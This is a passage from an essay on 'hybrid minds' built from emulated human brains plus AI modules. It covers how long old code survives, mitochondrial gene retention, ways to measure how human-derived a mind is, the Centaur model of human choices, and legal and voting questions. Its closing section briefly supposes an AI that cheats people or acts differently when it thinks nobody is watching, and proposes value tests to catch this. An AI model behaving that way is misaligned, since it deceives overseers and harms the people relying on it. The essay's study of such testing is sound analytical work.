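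A small gain also has to cover her costs. By djbinder's figures, her emulated brain would account for nearly all the expense of running the hybrid, and its limited speed could hold up everything else. Her employer could use the same tests that show where she helps to find out precisely when she had stopped being worth the expense. Employers rarely know this about biological staff, and people keep some jobs partly because nobody has measured what would happen without them.

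### What lasts in old software

Programmers have replaced parts of working systems for decades, and their records show when each line of code was added and removed. In *Software evolution*, Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021) followed 89 projects with at least ten years of history and found that half of all lines were changed or deleted within about 2.4 years. *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* (2016) gives a half-life of 6.6 years for the Linux operating system's core and about four months for Angular, a toolkit for building web applications.

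In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) studied 120 projects and found that the median line of code lasts 1.3 years if moving or rewriting it counts as the end of its life, and 3.0 years if a rewritten line counts as the same line. His method misses roughly a quarter of true deletions, so the real figure may be shorter.

By any of these measures, most old code disappears, but some lasts far longer than the average implies. In Git, the program many developers use to record changes to their code, 40 percent of lines were still there after ten years. If every line faced the same constant risk of removal, a half-life of six years would leave about 32 percent. *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* suggests that such projects contain some code that changes quickly and some that changes slowly.

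Spinellis and colleagues also found that a line's risk of being changed falls as it ages. Code may become entrenched, as Hanson thinks human minds might, but sorting alone could produce the same pattern. If half the lines in a program are fragile and half are durable, the fragile ones tend to be changed first. The average risk among the remaining lines then falls each year, even though no individual line has become safer. Similarly, the human functions that survived a hybrid's first ten upgrades would likely survive the eleventh, but that wouldn't make them permanent.

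Gurov's most useful finding for hybrids is about how lines of code get deleted. Of 11 million deletions, 45 percent happened because a programmer removed a whole file, and another 19 percent came in edits that removed more than a hundred lines from a file. Within a project, his models could barely predict which lines would be removed, but lines in some projects disappeared more than twelve times as fast as in others. A line's survival depends mostly on whether its file and project survive, whatever its own merits.

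This doesn't fit the idea that competition would erode a mind one small function at a time. The accountant's memory for faces might survive thirty years of upgrades because nobody has a reason to change that region, then disappear in a day when engineers redesign it for another purpose. Modularity could help or harm her. Clear interfaces make a part easier to replace, which worries Bostrom, but they also let engineers add new parts without disturbing the old ones. *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* speculates that this is why Linux has grown so steadily.

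A few systems last for generations. The United States tax agency keeps its main records of individual taxpayers in a system that dates from the 1960s, and has spent decades trying to replace it. Much of the code is in languages that few programmers still learn. Nobody would design it that way today, but a replacement would have to handle every taxpayer's history correctly from the first day, and an error in tax season would affect millions of people. The agency has built newer programs around the old system instead, as many banks have done with their old account software.

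These cases show that a core can survive without being the best at its job if a failure while replacing it would be expensive enough. But they are exceptions, which people notice because they are so old. For each one, owners have thrown away a great many programs of the same age. Companies do eventually replace even central systems, often at great expense. The old tax system still does roughly the job it did in the 1960s, while the agency adds new services elsewhere. A human core might last in the same way, as a stable part of a mind that grows mainly in other directions.

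### The genes that mitochondria kept

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy, descend from a bacterium that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. That bacterium had all the genes it needed to live alone. Human mitochondria have 13 genes for making proteins, and according to *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA*, genes in the cell's nucleus supply over 99 percent of their proteins.

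*Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024) explains that some genes of the bacterium that became the mitochondrion disappeared early because the host already had genes for the same work. Others moved to the nucleus, where they suffer fewer harmful mutations and the cell doesn't have to maintain so many copies. About 800 human genes seem to come from the bacterium, but only around 200 still make proteins for mitochondria. The rest do other work in the cell. A rewritten human function could similarly spread through designed AI after the emulation it came from is gone.

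Biologists disagree about why any genes stayed in the mitochondrion. One explanation is that some proteins are hard to import because they repel water, so they pass badly through the mitochondrion's membrane or end up in the wrong part of the cell. Another is that a mitochondrion that makes its own most important proteins can respond quickly when its energy supply goes wrong, without depending on a nucleus that serves hundreds of other mitochondria.

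Johnston's group tested such ideas by comparing thousands of mitochondrial genomes. Genes were more likely to stay if their proteins repelled water and if they sat near the centre of the structures they help to build. The gene's own chemical make-up also mattered, but nobody has established why. These patterns are statistical, but they also predicted which genes would stay in data the researchers had not used. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* objects that nobody has found a widely shared control system of the type the local-control explanation requires. *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane* replies that chloroplasts, which descend from different bacteria and capture light in plants, independently kept genes for the same type of energy-handling membrane, and it attributes both cases to the same pressure.

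For hybrids, the comparison supports Hanson's guess that the parts most connected to others will be the last to go, but it gives less support to the idea of a permanent human core. Many single-celled parasites that live without oxygen have lost all their mitochondrial DNA, and at least one organism has no trace of a mitochondrion left. *Why Chloroplasts and Mitochondria Contain Genomes* notes that mitochondria lose their genes when they stop using oxygen to release energy. The core genes lasted as long as the cell needed mitochondria to do that job. If clients stopped wanting human judgement on their accounts, the accountant's human core might disappear too.

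The two explanations also have different implications for her. If genes stay in place because delivery is difficult, her oldest networks would be safe until engineers could make a module that fits. If genes stay because local control is faster, the comparison may count against her, because the emulated part is likely to be the slowest part of a hybrid. Evolution also had to leave a living cell at every step, so some improvements may have been out of reach because the intermediate stages would have been fatal, but engineers can switch a hybrid off, rebuild several parts together and start it again.

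### How much is left after many upgrades

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers for a hybrid. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the original human part is a core that nobody ever replaces. Each upgrade replaces a fraction *r* of whatever remains of the rest. After *n* upgrades, the share of the original human part that is left is:

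share left = c + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ

If each upgrade replaces 5 percent, about 10 percent of the original is left after 45 upgrades when there is no core, and 28 percent when the core is a fifth of the original.

Slower replacement makes little difference in the end. If each upgrade replaced 2.5 percent instead of 5, a hybrid without a core would still fall to about 10 percent human after 90 upgrades. Over a long enough period only *c* matters, and disagreements about hybrids are largely about whether it is above zero. Moravec expects it to be zero for nearly every working mind. Hanson's two old networks would make it positive, at least for a long time.

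A permanent core and one that shrinks slowly look alike at first. The last column below shows a core that starts as a fifth of the original and loses half a percent of itself at each upgrade.

| Upgrades | No core | Permanent core | Slowly eroding core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| 45 | 10% | 28% | 24% |
| 100 | under 1% | 20% | 13% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 20% | 2% |

After ten upgrades an observer could hardly tell the two cores apart, but after 500 the outcomes are completely different. So even a real hybrid that kept its human core through its first few decades of upgrades would not settle the question. The software records fit the last column better than the permanent core, because they show code that changes slowly and little code that never changes.

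The model also assumes that parts disappear gradually, which Gurov's figures contradict. Suppose each upgrade carried a 1 percent chance that the owners would scrap the whole human part and start again. After 45 upgrades, the chance that none of it was left would be 36 percent, however well the core had resisted ordinary replacement.

### What could keep the core above zero

The cost of replacing a core protects it only while that cost exceeds the benefit. For the tax system, much of the cost is the labour of people who understand the old code and can test a new version. If AI becomes good at this work, replacing legacy systems, including the human mind, would get cheaper. An employer can also avoid the cost by leaving the accountant as she is and giving new clients to a purely designed auditor.

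A law could require a human-derived core even when it makes the work worse. Governments already have reasons to keep people in charge of some decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing a human-AI team with a person working alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But an employer could keep the core connected and give its output no weight. Inspectors would find it much easier to check that the core is there than that it has any influence.

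An owner could choose to keep a core that is neither useful nor required by law. If the accountant owns her own code, she can keep the networks she uses to remember her daughter for as long as she wants to and can pay to run them.

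## How much of a hybrid mind counts as human-derived

Even if the accountant keeps part of her original mind through dozens of upgrades, people may disagree about how human-derived she is, because they could count brain regions, computation, memories or influence over decisions. The simple model of repeated upgrades assumed that someone had already chosen which of these to count.

### One hybrid, several answers

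Suppose engineers divide the accountant's emulated brain into 100 regions. They keep 80 unchanged and replace the other 20 with small designed modules, each trained on the recorded activity of the region it replaced. They also attach an AI model that uses nine times as much computation as the emulation. The modules themselves use negligible computation.

If designed modules replace 20 of the 100 regions in an emulated woman's brain, she is 80 percent human-derived when measured by regions. She is only about 10 percent human-derived when measured by computation, if the emulated regions do one-tenth of it. One could also count all 100 regions as human-derived, because the modules took over their functions from her own brain.

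The share of parts shows how much of the original structure is still running, but it depends on how engineers divide the system. The 80 percent figure leaves out the attached AI because it isn't a brain region. If the AI counted as one part, her share would be 79 percent, and if engineers divided it into 900 parts, her share would be 8 percent. Counting parts also gives a region used to recognise printed digits the same weight as one used to decide whom to trust.

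The emulation's share of computation does take the attached AI into account, but a less efficient emulation gets a higher share. In djbinder's memo, an emulation needs about 20,000 chips and a leading AI model needs 8 to 16. If we use chips as a rough measure of computation, a hybrid of the two would be 99.9 percent human-derived even if the AI made every decision. A more efficient emulation that behaved in exactly the same way would lower that percentage.

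### Counting a whole population

Suppose there are 1,000 minds, of which 100 are plain emulations, 300 are hybrids like the accountant, and 600 are designed AIs. A mind counts as human-derived if more than half of it derives from a human.

| Measure | Human-derived share of each hybrid | Share of the 1,000 minds that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions still emulated | 80% | 40% |
| Computation | about 10% | 10% |
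| Descent of function, counting brain regions only | 100% | 40% |
| Any learning from human data | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes that all 600 designed AIs learned from human writing or behaviour, as today's language models do.

The threshold can make a gradual change look sudden. If every hybrid lost another 29 regions, the count by regions would still be 40 percent. If each then lost one more, exactly half of its regions would be emulated, and the count would fall to 10 percent.

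Averaging the shares avoids the jump and gives 34 percent by regions and 13 percent by computation. But an average of 34 percent could describe 340 intact emulations and 660 fully designed AIs, or 1,000 minds that are each about a third human-derived. The difference matters to anyone who cares about people and not just about brain tissue or code.

Copying distorts any count of minds. If an owner made 1,000 copies of one plain emulation, the human-derived share, measured by regions, would rise from 40 to 70 percent, even though no new person had joined the population.

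### What she remembers

Another measure is how much of a hybrid's stored information comes from the original person. This comes closer to capturing what makes the accountant different from anyone else. A generic emulation would score close to zero because it has nobody's memories.

It is hard to decide which information in a hybrid mind belongs to the person whose brain was emulated. Most of the data in an emulation describes neurons and synapses, and much of that would be similar in another person. Engineers would need to count only what would have been different if the person had lived a different life, and nobody knows how to separate that from the rest.

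The amount of information is also a poor guide to its importance. Knowing that she has a daughter takes far less storage than remembering the layout of every office she has audited. Information about her can exist outside her brain too, so a designed AI that learned from forty years of her letters would contain plenty of it without containing any part of her emulation.

### Who makes the decisions

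Her employer might care most about which parts affect her decisions. One way to measure this is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The parts join the group one at a time, in every possible order, and each part's share is the average of what it adds when it joins.

For a human part *H* and an AI part *A*, let *v* be how well a given combination performs. The human part's value is:

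value of H = ½ [v(H) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(H and A) − v(A)]

This gives one answer to the question of credit that the UCLA cursor experiment left open. If the paralysed participant's hit rate is 1 when he works alone and 3.9 with the copilot, and the copilot alone scores 0, his value is (1 + 3.9) / 2 = 2.45 and the copilot's is 1.45. He therefore gets about 63 percent of the credit.

Shapley values add up to the performance of the whole group. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also proves that adding a part that does nothing leaves every other part's value unchanged. An owner therefore couldn't reduce the accountant's share by attaching a thousand idle modules, which would work if shares were based on the number of parts.

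A group's share of the influence in a system can differ greatly from its share of the parts. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 "experts" (subnetworks that handle different inputs) in a language model. When they removed the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic, the model's score on school maths problems fell by 14 percent. Removing a single important expert lowered the score by about as much, and removing the top 40 brought it to zero. The accountant's 20 replaced regions could likewise have more influence than the 80 she kept.

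The values also depend on the task. In the same model, the middle layers mattered a lot for arithmetic but very little for recalling capital cities. A hybrid might be mostly human-derived when interviewing a client but mostly designed when adding up invoices.

Shapley values can also give credit to a part that no longer improves the result. Suppose the accountant alone catches 60 frauds out of 100, the AI alone catches 90, and together they also catch 90. Her Shapley value is 30, a third of the total, because it averages the 60 she would add without the AI and the zero she adds with it. But her employer could switch her off and still catch 90 frauds, so the useful figure for that decision is the zero she adds to the complete system.

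Measuring influence this way could also be cruel. Engineers would have to run her many times with different parts of her mind missing, and if emulations are conscious, some of those versions might suffer.

### Where a mind came from and how it behaves

Line of descent is easier to check, provided that engineers keep records of what they copied or trained each part from. But it depends on a mind's history, so it doesn't diminish as the mind changes. If engineers trained a module on one of the accountant's brain regions, then trained a better module on that one, and repeated this fifty times, the last module would still descend from her even if it worked nothing like her brain.

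Descent would also extend to any AI that borrowed her fraud-spotting module. Human family trees have the same problem, since a person has up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back but carries no DNA from many of them.

Someone who cares more about what a mind does than where it came from could measure how similar its values or behaviour are to a human's. This measure would detect a change that made an emulated person cruel but left her brain structure intact. Using it requires choosing whom to compare her with, such as her earlier self or an average person. It also requires choosing which situations to test, since two minds might handle a thousand ordinary audits identically but respond differently to a bribe.

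A mind can also resemble a human without working like one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that a system with real cognition and one without it may look equivalent to researchers who judge only by outputs. The paper critiques a designed AI trained to predict what people do.

### An AI trained on human choices

Language models learn by predicting human writing, so the designed parts of a hybrid mind can also contain something human. Most counts of the human-derived share treat those parts as containing nothing human. Max Schons told the Allen Institute that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, though not emulations.

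Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each session as text. Then they trained Llama, an open model from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice. They kept Llama's original 70 billion parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of that number.

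The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose choices it hadn't seen. It typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for specialised psychological models. (These percentages are converted from the paper's average scores.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some kinds of experiment that were missing from its training data, including logical reasoning.

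Only a tiny share of Centaur's parameters comes from the experiments, but those parameters improved its predictions in every experiment. Llama's original parameters were also influenced by humans, since Llama had learned from human writing.

Critics doubt that Centaur reaches its answers the way people do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on four tasks where it had done especially well. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. A participant who understood the new order would have pressed J, so Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether someone tends to repeat their last answer. But Centaur did better with the original text, so it was using some of the context.

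Later work weakens the claim that these models use only such cues. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. When the researchers hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but left participants' earlier choices visible, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. So the smaller models needed the content of the task, although this doesn't show they used it as people do. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but haven't refuted the broader programme.

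The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found more obvious differences in other tests, where Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans. Centaur may therefore predict which of two options people choose without having the limits that shape how they choose.

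### Less human as it becomes more useful

Developers usually turn a language model into a helpful assistant through further training, called post-training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this stage on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Models trained to follow instructions or reason step by step predicted human responses less well than the versions they came from.

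The average difference was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of training. But in the Qwen family of models, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the versions without post-training became better at predicting people. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers may remove human shortcuts and biases.

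Moravec and Bostrom expected competition to strip the human parts from uploads. Something slightly similar may already be happening to designed AI, because developers start with a model that imitates people and then train it to be more useful than an imitation. But Centaur's extra training shows that post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like.

### Training on brain activity

Researchers have also begun training AI on brain recordings. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes speech models trained on the brain responses of several people listening to speech. The models became better at predicting brain activity, including across different people, and at tasks that involve meaning.

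*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports a similar gain across two kinds of recording. Training the models on fMRI, which follows slow changes in blood flow, improved their predictions of much faster signals from electrodes on the brain. This suggests that the models learned something about the brain's response to language, and not just the quirks of one scanner.

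These models make it harder to separate human-derived parts from designed ones. The accountant's 20 modules learned from recordings of her brain regions. A brain-tuned speech model also learns from brain recordings, although its recordings are much coarser and come from several people. Centaur learned from people's choices, and an ordinary language model learns from text. Someone who counts the modules as human-derived because they learned their functions from a human brain needs a reason to exclude the other models.

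One possible reason is that the modules depend on a particular person. If the accountant had been more suspicious, a module trained on her judgement would have reflected that. But Centaur would be almost the same if any one of its 60,092 participants had not taken part, though it would be very different if people in general made different choices. So a designed AI can derive from humanity without deriving from any particular person.

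### Whether such systems are heirs

The case for calling these systems heirs begins with how children inherit a culture. A child hears a grandmother's stories, reads books and watches what people do, and we say that the grandmother passed something on even though nobody copied her synapses into the child. A language model has learned from far more human writing than any child could read. If humans had developed different languages, laws and jokes, the model would have learned those instead.

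The people who build designed AI also influence it. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that many young software engineers seem keen for software to replace human workers quickly, and seem to think this will give them a larger share of influence over the future. If he is right, they see designed AI as a way to pass on their own choices, though other people might not want so few to decide what is passed on.

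However, a system can learn about something without descending from it in a sense that matters. A program that predicts the weather depends on the weather but doesn't descend from it in that sense. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and that the same method could probably fit any data with enough regularity, including data that doesn't come from humans. For example, it could learn from invented people whose memories became clearer with time, a pattern that serious theories of human memory rule out.

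That is a good reason to deny that Centaur has inherited the structure of a human mind. It is a weaker reason to deny that Centaur has inherited human culture, because a child can also learn many different languages and customs, and its inheritance is Greek or Japanese because of what it learns. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur, like human participants, predicted people's strategies in economic games well (64 percent) and an artificial agent's poorly (35 percent). The trained model therefore isn't equally suited to every kind of behaviour, though the method may be general.

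A more practical objection is that if learning from human data is enough to make a mind human-derived, every mind in the example qualifies, so the count can't distinguish a world full of emulated people from one with none. Designed AIs can reasonably be called heirs in the sense that they inherit human culture, but they don't inherit anyone's brain structure, and they inherit at most fragments of people's memories. Whether they inherit human values has to be tested separately.

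### Deciding whether to accept an upgrade

The measure most relevant to the accountant's own survival is how many of her memories, intentions and habits remain and still affect what she does. These are the kind of psychological connections Parfit thought mattered. Her 80 remaining regions might preserve nearly all of them if the replaced ones handled sight and movement, or few if the replaced ones held her memories.

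Share of computation is no use for measuring how much of a hybrid mind is human-derived. If engineers connected an AI to an emulated person on Monday and disconnected it on Friday, her share would fall from nearly 100 percent to 10 percent and then recover, even if she had only checked the AI's lists all week.

Similarity helps only if the AI is compared with the accountant herself, and matching a general description of her wouldn't be enough. Binz and colleagues (2026) gave models details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, but this barely changed how well the models predicted that person's choices. An AI with the accountant's profile might behave like a plausible accountant without behaving like her.

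### Legal standing and responsibility

Lawyers already use the term "hybrid mind", usually for a living brain connected to an AI device. Bublitz (2022) argues in *Might artificial intelligence become part of the person* that such a device can legally become part of its user, like an arm or a heart. He thinks this is especially clear when the device supports abilities the law requires for making one's own decisions, such as reasoning, memory and self-control.

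On this view, a court would ask whether someone is a person and whether the device works as part of her. It wouldn't need to know whether she is 80 percent or 10 percent human-derived. Deliberately damaging the device might then be assault instead of property damage. Its makers could lose their property rights in it, including the right to stop her from changing its code.

This would give companies a reason to rent the AI to the accountant as an outside service. Bublitz thinks an AI running on remote computers could in principle be part of someone's mind, but he considers requiring that each mechanism belong to only one person at a time. If one AI served all 300 hybrids, it would fail that requirement and remain a tool, so a court would not count it as part of the accountant's mind even though it does nine-tenths of the computation.

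Taking back a device could also harm its user. In a 2024 paper, Cassinadri and Ienca examined whether removing a brain implant without the user's consent might violate that person's rights. ERA-NET NEURON, which funds brain research, lists the paper under a project on hybrid minds. If the accountant relies on a ledger module to remember what clients owe, a company that repossesses the module may be taking part of her memory.

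Bublitz's argument helps someone who is already an emulation much less. It starts with a living human, whom the law recognises as a person because she is human, and he sets aside the case of someone whose parts have all been replaced by technology. But an emulation might gain legal standing in another way. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that people who want legal personality for AI usually argue that it would be useful, and compare AI with companies. A company can own property and sue without being human, so this argument doesn't depend on human descent.

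Legislators could also create an intermediate status. Deibel, in *Demarcation problems in law and neurotechnology*, argues that combinations of humans and machines are hard to fit into the sharp divisions on which European private law rests, and that Roman jurists dealt with similar problems through a hybrid idea of legal subjects. Roman law also shows a danger of this approach. It treated slaves as property but let many of them run businesses for their owners, who benefited from their abilities without having to respect their freedom. An intermediate status might benefit employers in the same way, for example by letting the accountant sign contracts but not resign.

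Responsibility for harm is better judged by how much control a person has than by how much of the mind is human-derived. In a 2018 paper summarised by INTERFACES, a research project on brain–computer interfaces, Bublitz and colleagues ask whether the person, the machine, both or neither should answer for such harm. In his later article, Bublitz argues that people should be responsible for what their devices lead them to do, as they are for acting on unconscious desires, unless they lose control of their behaviour.

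Suppose the attached AI recommends approving false accounts. If the accountant could have understood the problem and refused, she should bear responsibility even though the AI did most of the thinking. If her employer set up the system so that her refusal had no effect, the employer should bear responsibility, even if 80 of her 100 brain regions are still emulated.

### Votes and property

If a government gave votes only to mostly human-derived minds, its choice of measure would determine who could vote. The 300 hybrids would qualify if it counted regions, and they would have three-quarters of the votes. If it measured computation instead, the 100 plain emulations would have all the votes.

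Owners could also manipulate the result. Under the computation rule, an owner could turn a hybrid into a voter just by slowing down the attached AI until it used less computation than the emulation, then restoring its speed after the election. Under either rule, he could make more copies of emulations that agreed with him. A human-derived share is therefore a poor basis for voting. The proposal from the discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to give all the copies of a person one shared vote would be safer because it doesn't depend on what the copies are made of.

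Line of descent is more useful for property, because courts need to know who takes over an existing claim. If the accountant had savings before her upgrades, courts could use records to identify which hybrid developed from her. Similarity would be a bad test, because any good imitation could claim her pension. Descent of function would be too broad, because every AI with a copy of her fraud-spotting module could ask for a share. She could avoid some disputes by naming one successor before anyone copies or divides her.

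### Whether human values last

Someone who mainly wants human values to persist should look at what minds do and try to achieve, including when doing the right thing requires sacrifice. Tests of descent and computation would not show whether those values persist, since a cruel emulation could pass both.

General similarity to human behaviour isn't enough either. Many of the experiments used to train Centaur tested learning, memory and gambling, and people's answers contain mistakes as well as preferences. If post-training makes a model less likely to fall for a misleading puzzle, the model becomes less human-like but doesn't necessarily care less about people. An AI could also reproduce every common arithmetic error and still be willing to cheat people.

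A better test would present a mind with conflicts where values matter, such as a chance to profit from a lie or to take power. Researchers would vary the details to catch memorised answers, and check whether the mind still acted well when it thought nobody was watching. They would also have to decide whose values to use as the standard, since people disagree about many of these cases.

The values must also influence what the hybrid does. The accountant's hatred of fraud would protect nobody if the attached AI ignored her objections, so researchers would need to measure both what she values and how often her judgement changes the decision.
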